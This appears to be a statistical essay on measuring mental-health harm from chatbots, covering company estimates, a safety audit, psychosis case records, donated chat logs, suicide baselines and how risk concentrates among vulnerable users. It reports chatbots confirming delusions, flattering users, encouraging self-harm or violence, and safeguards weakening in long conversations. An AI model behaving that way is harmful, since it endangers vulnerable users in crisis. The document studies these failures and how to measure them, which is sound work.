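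The estimates could also be quite wrong. OpenAI calls them an initial analysis and warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. Its post doesn't give the detector's precision or recall. The user figures are especially sensitive to false alarms, because someone who sends 25 messages a week could be wrongly flagged for any one of them. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 message in 36,000 and OpenAI counted every user with at least one flag, the psychosis group would include about 0.07% of users even if none of them had symptoms. OpenAI may well have checked flagged users more carefully, but readers can't tell. Missed cases would make the figures too low.

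The falls of 65% to 80% describe the model's replies, so they are more relevant to safety. But without the starting rate, they don't show how often the model still fails. A 65% fall could take the failure rate in these conversations from 20% to 7%, or from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,900. False alarms can make an improvement look smaller than it is. If the true failure rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, but the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of good replies both times, the measured fall would be 60% instead of 90%. If the new model's bad replies are subtler and the judge misses more of them, the measured fall will be too large.

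Clinicians separately checked the improvement for OpenAI by rating replies to difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. These figures aren't directly comparable with the reductions measured in live traffic, which are relative to an earlier version of GPT-5, but they make it more likely that the improvement was real.

If clinicians make mistakes independently and equally often in both directions, their agreement rate of 71% to 77% implies that each is wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. A single clinician's verdict is therefore not a reliable standard for evaluating an automated judge on difficult replies like these.

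OpenAI also chose which numbers to release. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research at the company, as saying that AI companies in general are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. The October post gives the fall of 65% to 80% in its subtitle but never gives the rate of bad replies in live traffic.

OpenAI partly filled that gap in 2026 by publishing live rates to check its replay forecasts. For GPT-5.4, it reported a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 for unsafe help with self-harm or suicide. That figure also depends on the judge's accuracy, because a false alarm rate of 2 in 100,000 would account for more than half of it.

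OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated its estimates of how many users are in distress. Its main mental health release since those estimates, *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), presents a test of models' replies that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. In its first report on teenagers, in October 2026, OpenAI said that they use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, according to 凤凰网, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break.

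### Slingshot's audit of Ash

Slingshot audited 20,000 conversations and published the number at each stage, which companies rarely do. Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to the use of their data. An automated judge read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the judge flagged a conversation that Ash's safety classifier had not, two clinical psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

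| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that had to flag a conversation | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed to involve suicide or self-harm risk | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm. In one, the user's last message was only the letters "SH". In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user down without mentioning a hotline, and the user later left a comment thanking Ash. Stamatis and colleagues describe these as edge cases, which seems fair.

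For suicide risk, zero failures in 20,000 conversations give a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.015%. For self-harm, three failures give an observed rate of 0.015% and an upper bound of 0.039%, or 0.044% using a two-sided 95% interval.

These bounds hold only if the judge missed nothing. If it missed half of the failures, the bounds would double to 0.03% and 0.08%, so Stamatis and colleagues call their failure rate a lower bound. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations would have given some idea of how much the judge missed. So would the number of real cases that the classifier caught and the judge didn't.

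The stricter threshold in December made misses more likely than in September. Suppose each of the judge's runs has a 60% chance of recognising a subtle case, independently of the others. At least one of four runs would then flag it 97% of the time, but at least three would do so only 48% of the time. The stricter threshold saved the psychologists effort, since 51% of the conversations they read in December involved a real risk, compared with 16% in September. But because the threshold changed, we can't tell whether Ash improved or the December audit overlooked its failures. With only three failures, chance could also explain the difference.

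The paper also reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or three failures among the 800 conversations the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those. Excluding them leaves at most 536 risky conversations, so the failure rate among risky conversations is at least 0.56%.

The audit covers only one kind of failure, the absence of crisis resources, which belongs at the bottom of the severity scale for the running service. A conversation passed if Ash gave the hotline number, whatever else Ash said. No one reviewed the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged. They passed because the classifier automatically shows a banner with crisis resources. If Ash had encouraged suicide in one of them, the audit would not have counted it as a failure. The audit also didn't check whether Ash reinforced delusions or mania.

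Slingshot had an interest in a favorable result. Four of the paper's six authors work there, and the researchers chose the event, the thresholds and the conversations that psychologists would read. An ethics board at New York University approved the study, but that isn't an independent check of the count. An outside auditor could start with the 456 conversations that passed because of the banner. Reading them at two minutes each would take about 15 hours.

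## Finding out whether people were harmed

Detectors can find harmful replies, but not the injuries that follow them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. If a user in crisis stops writing, the log looks the same whether they died, recovered or switched to another chatbot.

The example service's figure of 10 harmful outcomes a week assumes that 1 in 10 harmful replies leads to a harmful outcome, and that share is invented. To measure the real share, investigators have to connect conversations to what happened to the people in them. Most of the evidence so far comes from working in the other direction, from people who were harmed back to their conversations.

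### Case reports and clinic records

The first evidence of a new kind of injury is often a doctor's account of one patient. *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who developed it in connection with chatbot use. She was also taking a stimulant for ADHD and had a "36-hour sleep deficit" from being on call. Stimulants and lack of sleep can both contribute to psychosis, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot contributed. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several factors and not the main cause. Reports like these make it plausible that chatbots contribute to psychosis, but they can't show how often this happens because they leave out the users who stay well.

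Hospital records cover many more people. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a search of Vanderbilt University Medical Center's records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". Zachary Bergson and colleagues at the center kept only the 73 patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read these patients' notes and classified 28 as having AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 17 had used chatbots without any apparent effect, and 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using it.

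The 28 cases came from 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there, or about 1 in 7,700, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Of the 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the cases and had rarely set off new ones.

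The first-episode result may mean that people are most vulnerable when psychosis is just beginning. But first-episode patients tend to be young, so they may use chatbots more, and clinicians may ask new patients more questions. The 61% is also a share of the cases, so it doesn't measure how likely a chatbot is to make a first-episode patient worse.

Psychiatric News also reports that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was particularly harmful, because about 16 cases would have fallen in that period at a steady rate, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were growing.

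*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) covered the study for the news site PsyPost. The study is better evidence that cases are real than that they are rare. It could find a case only if a clinician had written down one of the search terms. If clinicians had recorded chatbot use in only a tenth of the true cases, there would have been 280 cases. The denominator is also too broad, since it includes patients without psychosis and patients who never used a chatbot. The hospital doesn't know how many conversations its patients had, so nobody can convert 1 in 7,700 patients into a rate per conversation.

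A Danish study has the same limits. Researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of the 38, or about 1 in 4,900 of all the patients. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks these cases are only "the tip of the iceberg", but the researchers emphasise that they haven't shown a direct causal link.

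OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is less careful about causation. It describes the Danish study as a case in which chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health and even suicides. Anyone who counted incidents from such a monitor would be treating suspected causes as established.

A lack of cases can mislead too. Harvard (2026) reports that the psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients with AI psychosis at his Boston clinic, but it never came. Suppose a service with 200 million users caused psychosis in 1 of every 100,000 users a year. A clinic serving an area with 250,000 of those users would see two or three cases a year, too few to look like a wave. Across all users, there would be 2,000 cases a year.

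### Donated chat logs and lawsuits

Medical notes rarely record what the chatbot wrote, so some researchers have asked users for their conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 people. Some had answered a survey for users who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit support group for such users, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs that weren't in English, were hard to read by computer, or showed no sign of delusions.

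A language model labelled every message for 28 features, such as whether the user showed delusional thinking. On a test sample, it agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Because the subject is sensitive, two researchers read all 81 messages the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

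When users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases, according to the paper's introduction and one of its charts. The main text gives 17%, which is almost exactly the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence, so the two figures may be swapped there.

We can't infer from the 9.9% how often chatbots encourage suicidal users in general. Suppose 10,000 users each mention suicidal thoughts once, and the chatbot encourages 10 of them. If all 10 donate their logs but only 90 of the others do, encouragement will appear in 10% of the donated logs, a hundred times the true rate. Moore and colleagues say their sample isn't representative. They selected people because something had gone wrong, so the study lacks the harmless conversations needed to calculate a rate per conversation.

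The study also lacks a comparison group. In the donated logs, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of its messages. That would suggest that flattery contributes to delusions only if chatbots flattered similar but unharmed users less often. A case-control study could compare logs from both groups. If 60% of the harmed users and 30% of the others had received a certain kind of reply, the odds of having received it would be 3.5 times as high among the harmed users. Researchers could calculate this ratio without knowing how many conversations took place on the service.

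*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project had collected almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June 2026. The project's founder estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone looking for therapy. The sample is self-selected, but the estimate is a good reason not to limit an outcome study to people who use chatbots for mental health.

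Lawsuits can produce more complete evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over its records and make witnesses testify under oath. Moore and colleagues mention seven suits that two legal groups filed against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide. But a complaint gives only one side, and if the parties settle, a court may never test its claims. Lawsuits also come disproportionately from families who found the chat logs and could get a lawyer, so the number of suits is a poor measure of the number of injuries.

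Cohort studies avoid some of this selection by following users and a comparison group from the start, and register studies make a similar comparison using official records. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles, including conceptual papers, tests of chatbots on invented cases, and studies that correlate problematic use with symptoms. Such a correlation doesn't show whether the use or the symptoms came first.

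### The baseline problem

Some users would come to harm even if the chatbot had no effect on them. More than 720,000 people die by suicide every year, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. If 10% of people use the chatbot and have the same risk as everyone else, about 72,000 users a year will die by suicide, or about 1,400 a week. Fortune (2025) reports a similar estimate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who started from 15,000 suicides a week, assumed that 10% of those people used ChatGPT, and arrived at about 1,500.

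Suppose the chatbot raises its users' risk by 1%. The number of deaths in a period typically varies by about the square root of the expected number, so nobody could notice an excess much smaller than that.

| Period | Expected deaths among users | Added by a 1% excess | Typical chance variation | Gap between two baseline estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 1,400 | 14 | 37 | 50 |
| Year | 72,000 | 720 | 268 | 2,600 |
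| Ten years | 720,000 | 7,200 | 850 | 26,000 |

In a single week, chance variation is far too large for the excess to be detected. Over a year, the excess is 2.7 times the typical chance variation, so a statistician would probably detect it if the baseline were known exactly, but it isn't. *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* estimates 746,000 suicides in 2021, with an uncertainty range that starts at about 692,000. A tenth of the gap between 746,000 and WHO's 720,000 is 2,600 deaths a year, more than three times the excess. Ten years of data would make chance variation smaller relative to the excess, but the error in the baseline would grow as fast as the excess.

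The number of users would have to be known just as exactly. If 10.1% of people used the service instead of 10%, there would be 720 more expected deaths a year. Users' suicide risk may also differ from everyone else's. WHO reports that 73% of suicides in 2021 occurred in low- and middle-income countries, where chatbots may be less common. If users' risk was 5% below average for such reasons, there would be 3,600 fewer deaths among them a year than expected. Even if the service then caused 720 extra deaths, it would appear to reduce suicides.

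A critic therefore can't blame the chatbot for every user who dies by suicide. If it raised suicides among its users by 1%, it would have contributed to 720 of 72,720 deaths, or about 1 in 100. Those 720 extra deaths a year would be too few to notice in suicide rates, so a company can't conclude that its chatbot is safe just because the rates haven't visibly risen. Even 520 suicides a year in the running example would be only about 3% of the roughly 18,000 expected among the service's 200 million users.

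The chatbot can account for a much larger share of deaths in a narrower group. If it multiplies a group's risk of death by *R*, the excess makes up (*R* − 1)/*R* of the group's deaths. For all users in the example, *R* is 1.01 and the share is about 1%. If a harmful reply doubles a person's risk over the following month, the share is half among people who received such a reply. Investigating deaths that follow a known harmful reply is therefore much more informative than counting deaths among all users.

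### How drug regulators handle it

Drug regulators face the same difficulty when patients become suicidal while taking a medicine. They collect spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients and manufacturers describe injuries they suspect a drug caused. These reports are good at revealing unexpected dangers but can't show how common those dangers are. openFDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*, a guide to the US Food and Drug Administration's public data, warns that nobody has verified the cause of the reported events and that publicity can affect how many people report. The FDA also receives duplicate reports when a patient and a manufacturer both report the same event.

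Most drug injuries are never reported to the regulator. A review by Hazell and Shakir, which *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises, found that the median under-reporting rate across studies in 12 countries was 94%, with the middle half of the estimates running from 82% to 98%. Even serious injuries go unreported, and *Why are there deadly drugs?* gives a rate of up to 96% for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction. If a similar system for chatbots received 30 reports of psychosis, under-reporting of 82% to 98% would imply about 170 to 1,500 cases. Doctors would probably report an even smaller share of chatbot injuries, because they know which drugs they prescribed but may not know that a patient has been using a chatbot.

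Regulators therefore treat reports as a reason to investigate. After reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, the FDA compared patients who took the drugs with patients who didn't. It combined 91 placebo-controlled trials, with 60,338 patients on a GLP-1 drug and 47,572 on a placebo, according to Pharmacy Times. It also used insurance claims and health records to compare self-harm among people starting a GLP-1 drug and people starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, another diabetes drug. That study included 2,243,138 new users, according to The Medical Letter.

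Neither comparison showed an increased risk, and in January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from the drugs' labels. The Sentinel Initiative, which runs the records system, says the agency also considered published studies. The spontaneous reports alone could not have shown whether the drugs increased the risk, because they had no comparison group.

The second study shows how to choose a comparison group. Comparing patients on GLP-1 drugs with the general public would have confused the effects of the drugs with those of diabetes. Patients starting one diabetes drug are much more similar to patients starting another. Comparing heavy chatbot users with non-users would cause a similar problem, since loneliness or early psychosis may lead people to use a chatbot more. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the computational-health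 scientist Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. A fairer study might compare people who started using one chatbot with people who started using another in the same month.

### What chatbot companies could copy

A reporting system would be the easiest part to copy. California's companion chatbot law, in force since the start of 2026, already calls for reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to Mills Rodrigo. Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers and health authorities anonymised data on confirmed injuries and borderline cases. A useful report would need to include the conversation, the model version and a clinician's account of what else was happening in the patient's life.

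Hospitals could collect better data by asking every patient with psychosis about chatbot use. In Vanderbilt's records, 28 of the 45 patients (62%) with documented chatbot use had AI psychosis. That share is probably far too high, because clinicians are more likely to write down chatbot use when it worries them.

Companies can also assign versions of a chatbot to users at random, which drug regulators can't easily do with a medicine that is already on sale. A company that isn't sure whether a new safeguard works could give it to a random half of its users first. The two groups would be alike on average, including in the problems their users have, so the company could compare them without knowing the worldwide suicide rate.

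Suicide is too rare for such a trial to detect small effects. At the global rate of about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a one-year trial would need about 1.7 billion users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference. Suicide attempts are more common, and WHO says there may be more than 20 for each adult who dies by suicide. If records captured 20 attempts per death, about 3.5 million users in each group would be enough to detect a 5% difference. The service has enough users for that, although many attempts never appear in hospital records.

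The company would still have to find out which users attempted suicide. It could do this through record linkage, which matches two sets of records for the same people. The company would send a trusted third party its users' identifying details, the dates they used the service, the model version they used, and perhaps whether a detector had flagged them. Hospitals and death registries would send the dates of admissions and deaths. The third party would match the records, remove the names and give researchers the combined table, which wouldn't have to include any messages.

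Anonymised chat logs can't replace a study that links users to death records, because researchers can't match them to death certificates. To link the records, researchers need names or other identifiers from the start, and many users have given the company only an email address. They also need a legal basis, which for most services would probably be consent. If users in crisis refuse more often than others, the study will miss many of the people it most needs to include. Random assignment would keep the comparison fair among those who agree, but it wouldn't show what happened to the rest.

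### Counting the people a chatbot helps

Chatbots may also prevent some injuries. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had significantly fewer symptoms after using a generative AI chatbot than people on a waiting list. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* reports preliminary evidence that Woebot and Wysa, two mental health chatbots, may help with depression and anxiety. The Danish researchers found 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

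This is reasonable evidence that a purpose-built chatbot can help some people more than waiting does. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose chatbots, or about how any chatbot compares with a therapist. Østergaard says he is "not impressed" by the trials so far. The trials are also poorly suited to finding rare harm. By the rule of three, if none of the 200 chatbot users in a trial attempted suicide, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as 1.5%.

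For many people, though, the alternative to a chatbot is no help. Mills Rodrigo cites a US government study in which 40% of adolescents who had a major depressive episode in 2023 received no mental health treatment. A reporting system would not count those a chatbot helped, because people don't report suicide attempts that were avoided.

A randomised comparison measures the harm a new chatbot version causes minus the harm it prevents. Suppose the new version causes 300 suicide attempts in its half of the users and prevents 500. The trial would show 200 fewer attempts in that half than in the other. It wouldn't show that the new version had caused any attempts unless the researchers also compared the two versions separately among the users most likely to be harmed, such as people with a history of psychosis.

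## When the harm falls on a few users

An average harm rate can look low while a small group of users faces a serious risk. Suppose a service has 100 million users who hold 1 billion conversations a month, and 1 conversation in a million contains a harmful reply. That makes 1,000 harmful replies a month. Suppose also that 900 of them go to 100,000 vulnerable users, who make up 0.1% of all users.

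| Group | Users | Harmful replies a month | Risk per user per month | Risk per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% | about 10% |
| Everyone else | 99.9 million | 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 83,000 |
| All users | 100 million | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 8,300 |

The average is 900 times too low for the vulnerable users and ten times too high for everyone else.

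The difference matters for any limit on individual risk. Suppose 1 in 10 harmful replies leads to a harmful outcome, and we again count each outcome as a death to be cautious. The average user's yearly risk is 1 in 83,000, which falls in HSE's tolerable middle band. A vulnerable user's yearly risk is about 1 in 100, or 100 times HSE's limit for members of the public.

The yearly figure of 10% assumes that the same people stay vulnerable all year. If each person's crisis lasts a month and someone else then takes their place, 1.2 million people pass through the group in a year, and each faces the 0.9% risk once. Both cases produce the same number of harmful replies, so a company can tell them apart only by following users over time.

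### Why the risk concentrates

A vulnerable user in this example has 9,000 times the risk that other users have. Several smaller differences can multiply to a ratio this large, though it sounds implausible for a single cause. If vulnerable users have ten times as many conversations, their conversations are five times as long, and each reply is 180 times as likely to be harmful, their risk is 9,000 times as high.

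Some evidence suggests that people in difficulty use chatbots more. OpenAI and MIT ran a randomised trial in which a few participants used ChatGPT far longer than the study required. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), these participants were more likely to report lower well-being than at the start. Emotionally charged conversations were concentrated among a small subset of heavy users, and the researchers warn that averaging over the whole platform may hide effects on such a group. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) attributes the loneliness and dependence found in this research mainly to the most isolated participants. The participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so distress may have led to the heavy use.

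Reports of harm fit this pattern but can't confirm it. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 42 of 185 reports (23%) mention intensive use and 29 (16%) mention lost sleep. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether 23% is high. Intensive use appears in 31% of reports about someone else but only 15% of reports people made about themselves. Users may not see their own use as excessive, or relatives may notice only the most extreme cases.

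Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. In the donated chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, conversations where the chatbot used certain tactics ran about twice as long as others. The tactics may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted such replies and also stayed longer.

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. Suppose the chance that a reply is harmful starts at 1 in a million and doubles every 100 replies. A chat with 10 replies then has about a 1 in 97,000 chance of containing a harmful one. A chat with 500 replies is 50 times as long, but its chance is more than 400 times as high, at about 1 in 220.

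Nobody has measured a curve like this for catastrophic replies, though related tests point the same way. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and Jiang (2026) put three leading models through long mental health conversations. They argue that filters now catch most openly dangerous words, and that the greater danger is a model that gradually crosses boundaries as it tries to comfort the user. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep their position when someone suggests another answer. Some models that first declined to answer later accepted wrong suggestions about as often as right ones, at rates of up to 50%. Those were question-and-answer tests, so they show that models can give way under pressure, but not that crisis safeguards do.

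Finally, the risk to each user accumulates over time. At 0.9% a month, a user who stays vulnerable for three years has a 28% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply. One bad conversation may also lead to another. *Technological folie à deux* describes a feedback loop in which a chatbot reinforces a user's mistaken belief, and the user grows more attached to the chatbot and more isolated from other people, who could question the belief.

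### How harmless use hides the harm

Growth in harmless conversations can hide a rise in harm, as well as lower the harm rate without making anyone safer, as the programming tool did earlier. Suppose that over a year, conversations on the example service grow from 1 billion to 3 billion a month. None of the added conversations are risky, but harmful replies to vulnerable users rise from 900 to 1,200 a month. The overall rate falls from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 2.3 million, so the company can truthfully announce a 57% improvement even though the risk to each vulnerable user rose by a third.

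A rate per user avoids this problem, but it can mislead when the number of users grows. If 100 million new people joined and hardly any were vulnerable, the average risk per user would nearly halve, even though the same number of vulnerable people received harmful replies. To show whether harm is falling, a company therefore also has to publish the number of events and the rate within each group.

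### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

The best public data on how risk varies between kinds of use come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on several scales (none, mild, moderate or severe).

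The scales measure what the researchers call disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. Severe reality distortion potential, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In about 1 in 300, the user was severely vulnerable, for example because they were in an acute crisis. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

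The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If software conversations tripled and everything else stayed the same, total traffic would grow by 80% and the overall rate could fall by as much as 44%, even though Claude's behaviour in conversations about relationships hadn't changed. For the same reason, a chatbot used mostly for programming will look safer than one used mostly for personal conversations.

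Moderate and severe ratings were also more common when the user was more vulnerable or more dependent on Claude. In most groups of conversations with reality distortion potential, the distortion grew over time. The other two kinds mostly stayed level, so the case for monitoring long conversations is strongest when they involve delusions.

More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If the model wrongly rated even 1 in 2,500 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 0.076%. The figure could also be too low, because the screening step dropped a little over 10% of the conversations that should have received a moderate or severe rating.

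A high rating also means only that a conversation could lead someone astray. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that this had happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs, such as a user acting on a false belief that Claude had confirmed, in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, they found signs that users had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They consider these figures a lower bound, because people may regret something weeks later without telling Claude.

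For privacy reasons, the researchers examined each conversation on its own, so the study can't show whether the risk was concentrated among a few users. The 0.076% represents about 1,140 conversations. They could have come from 1,140 people who each had one bad conversation, which would be a fairly widespread problem. They could also have come from 100 people who had about 11 each, which would be a severe problem for a small group that the company could perhaps identify and help.

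Users' ratings wouldn't reveal the problem. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The people who leave feedback may not be typical, but a company that used satisfaction as a sign of safety could still judge these conversations safer than average.

### When the judge knows who is asking

The same reply can be safe for one user and dangerous for another. A plan for eating less may be sensible for most people but harmful for someone with an eating disorder. A judge who sees only the conversation often won't know which kind of user is asking, and so may miss that the harm is concentrated among a few users.

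Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured the effect. They gave 48 questions about health and personal finance to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium or high vulnerability who might ask these questions. The highly vulnerable people had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An automated judge scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, once without the user's profile and once with it.

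For high-vulnerability users, the typical score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge was given their profile. For medium-vulnerability users, it fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For low-vulnerability users, it stayed the same or rose. If a company counted scores of 3 or lower as harmful, a typical reply to a high-vulnerability user would count as harmful only when the judge had the profile.

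The researchers tested whether users could solve the problem by explaining their situation. They added up to five personal details to each question, choosing details that professionals considered important or that users said they would be likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same. With five details, the score for high-vulnerability users rose to almost 4, but it was still about a point lower than when the judge didn't see the profile.

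The main weakness is the judge, whose scores Kempermann and colleagues didn't check against those of human experts. A model that reads about a poor, isolated and ill user may lower its score whatever the reply contains. They could test for this by checking whether the judge also marks down replies that experts consider safe for that particular user. Until someone does, the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its two-point size. The result also concerns advice on health and money, so it doesn't measure how often conversations with users in crisis go wrong.

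### Many warnings in one account

Many flagged messages can come from one user. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. It alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that by March he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day.

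OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. Other families' lawsuits over suicides were still in court in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

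The flags concern self-harm content, so even if the count is right, it doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's replies were harmful. But common statistics would hide these flags. Among billions of messages, 377 flags would not change any published rate, and the share of weekly users with at least one flag would count an account with 20 flags in a week the same as an account with one.

Repeated flags are also much more informative than single ones. Suppose the example service from the earlier sections, with 200 million users who each send 25 messages a week, uses a detector that wrongly flags 1 message in 1,000. If one flag triggered a review, the service would wrongly review about 5 million users a week. If a review required three flags in a week, it would wrongly review only about 450, provided the detector's mistakes were independent.

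False flags wouldn't be fully independent, because a novelist writing about a suicide might trigger the detector every day. Heavy users would also need a higher threshold, because someone who sends 2,000 messages a week would receive about two false flags, though almost never 20. Even so, when harm is concentrated in a few users, a company that looks at whole accounts may find the most evidence about the people at greatest risk.

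### How vaccine regulators handled a concentrated risk

Health authorities faced a similar problem in 2021 with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after mRNA vaccination against Covid-19. By June, US authorities had received about 1,200 reports of it after nearly 300 million doses, or 4 per million. Reports were much more common among young males. There were about 41 per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29, compared with 4 among females of the same age and 2 among men 30 and over.

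Officials changed their advice to reflect this. The US Food and Drug Administration added a warning, but US officials kept recommending the vaccines to everyone aged 12 and over because they judged that the benefits outweighed the risk even for young men. In October 2021, Finland stopped giving Moderna's vaccine to men under 30 and offered them Pfizer's instead. In early 2022, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said an eight-week gap between the first two doses might be best for some people, especially males aged 12 to 39.

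An average of 4 per million would have given no reason to treat young men differently. Once authorities knew who was at risk, they could reduce the danger to that group without withdrawing a useful product from everyone else. A chatbot company could likewise end long late-night conversations sooner, or use a more cautious model, only for users who show signs of a crisis.

Vaccine officials could identify the group at risk because clinics record each patient's age and sex. A chatbot company may not know a user's real age, let alone whether the user has a history of psychosis.

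### What to report instead

A useful report on the service at the start of this section would give the risk per user over a stated period, the risk in each stratum, an upper confidence bound for the worst stratum, and the share of harmful replies that go to the highest-risk users. The headline figure would change from 1 in a million conversations to a risk of 0.9% a month for the most vulnerable 0.1% of users, who receive 90% of the harmful replies.

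The company should choose its strata for reasons that don't depend on the results. Teenagers and the heaviest users are obvious candidates, as are people in a first episode of psychosis, who made up most of the cases in Vanderbilt's records. As with simulated crises, the company has to get the size of each stratum from live data, which can also show how often the same people return.

The upper bound stops a company from reporting zero for a group it has barely examined. If it checked 10,000 vulnerable users for a month and found 90 harmful replies, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.1%. If it checked only 50 users and found no harmful replies, the bound would be 5.8%.

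The share of harmful replies that went to the top users can mislead if the company ranks users by how many they received. With 1,000 harmful replies and 100 million users, at most 1,000 people receive any, so the top 0.001% of users would account for all of them even if the replies were distributed at random. The company has to rank users by something it measured beforehand, such as hours of use in the previous month.

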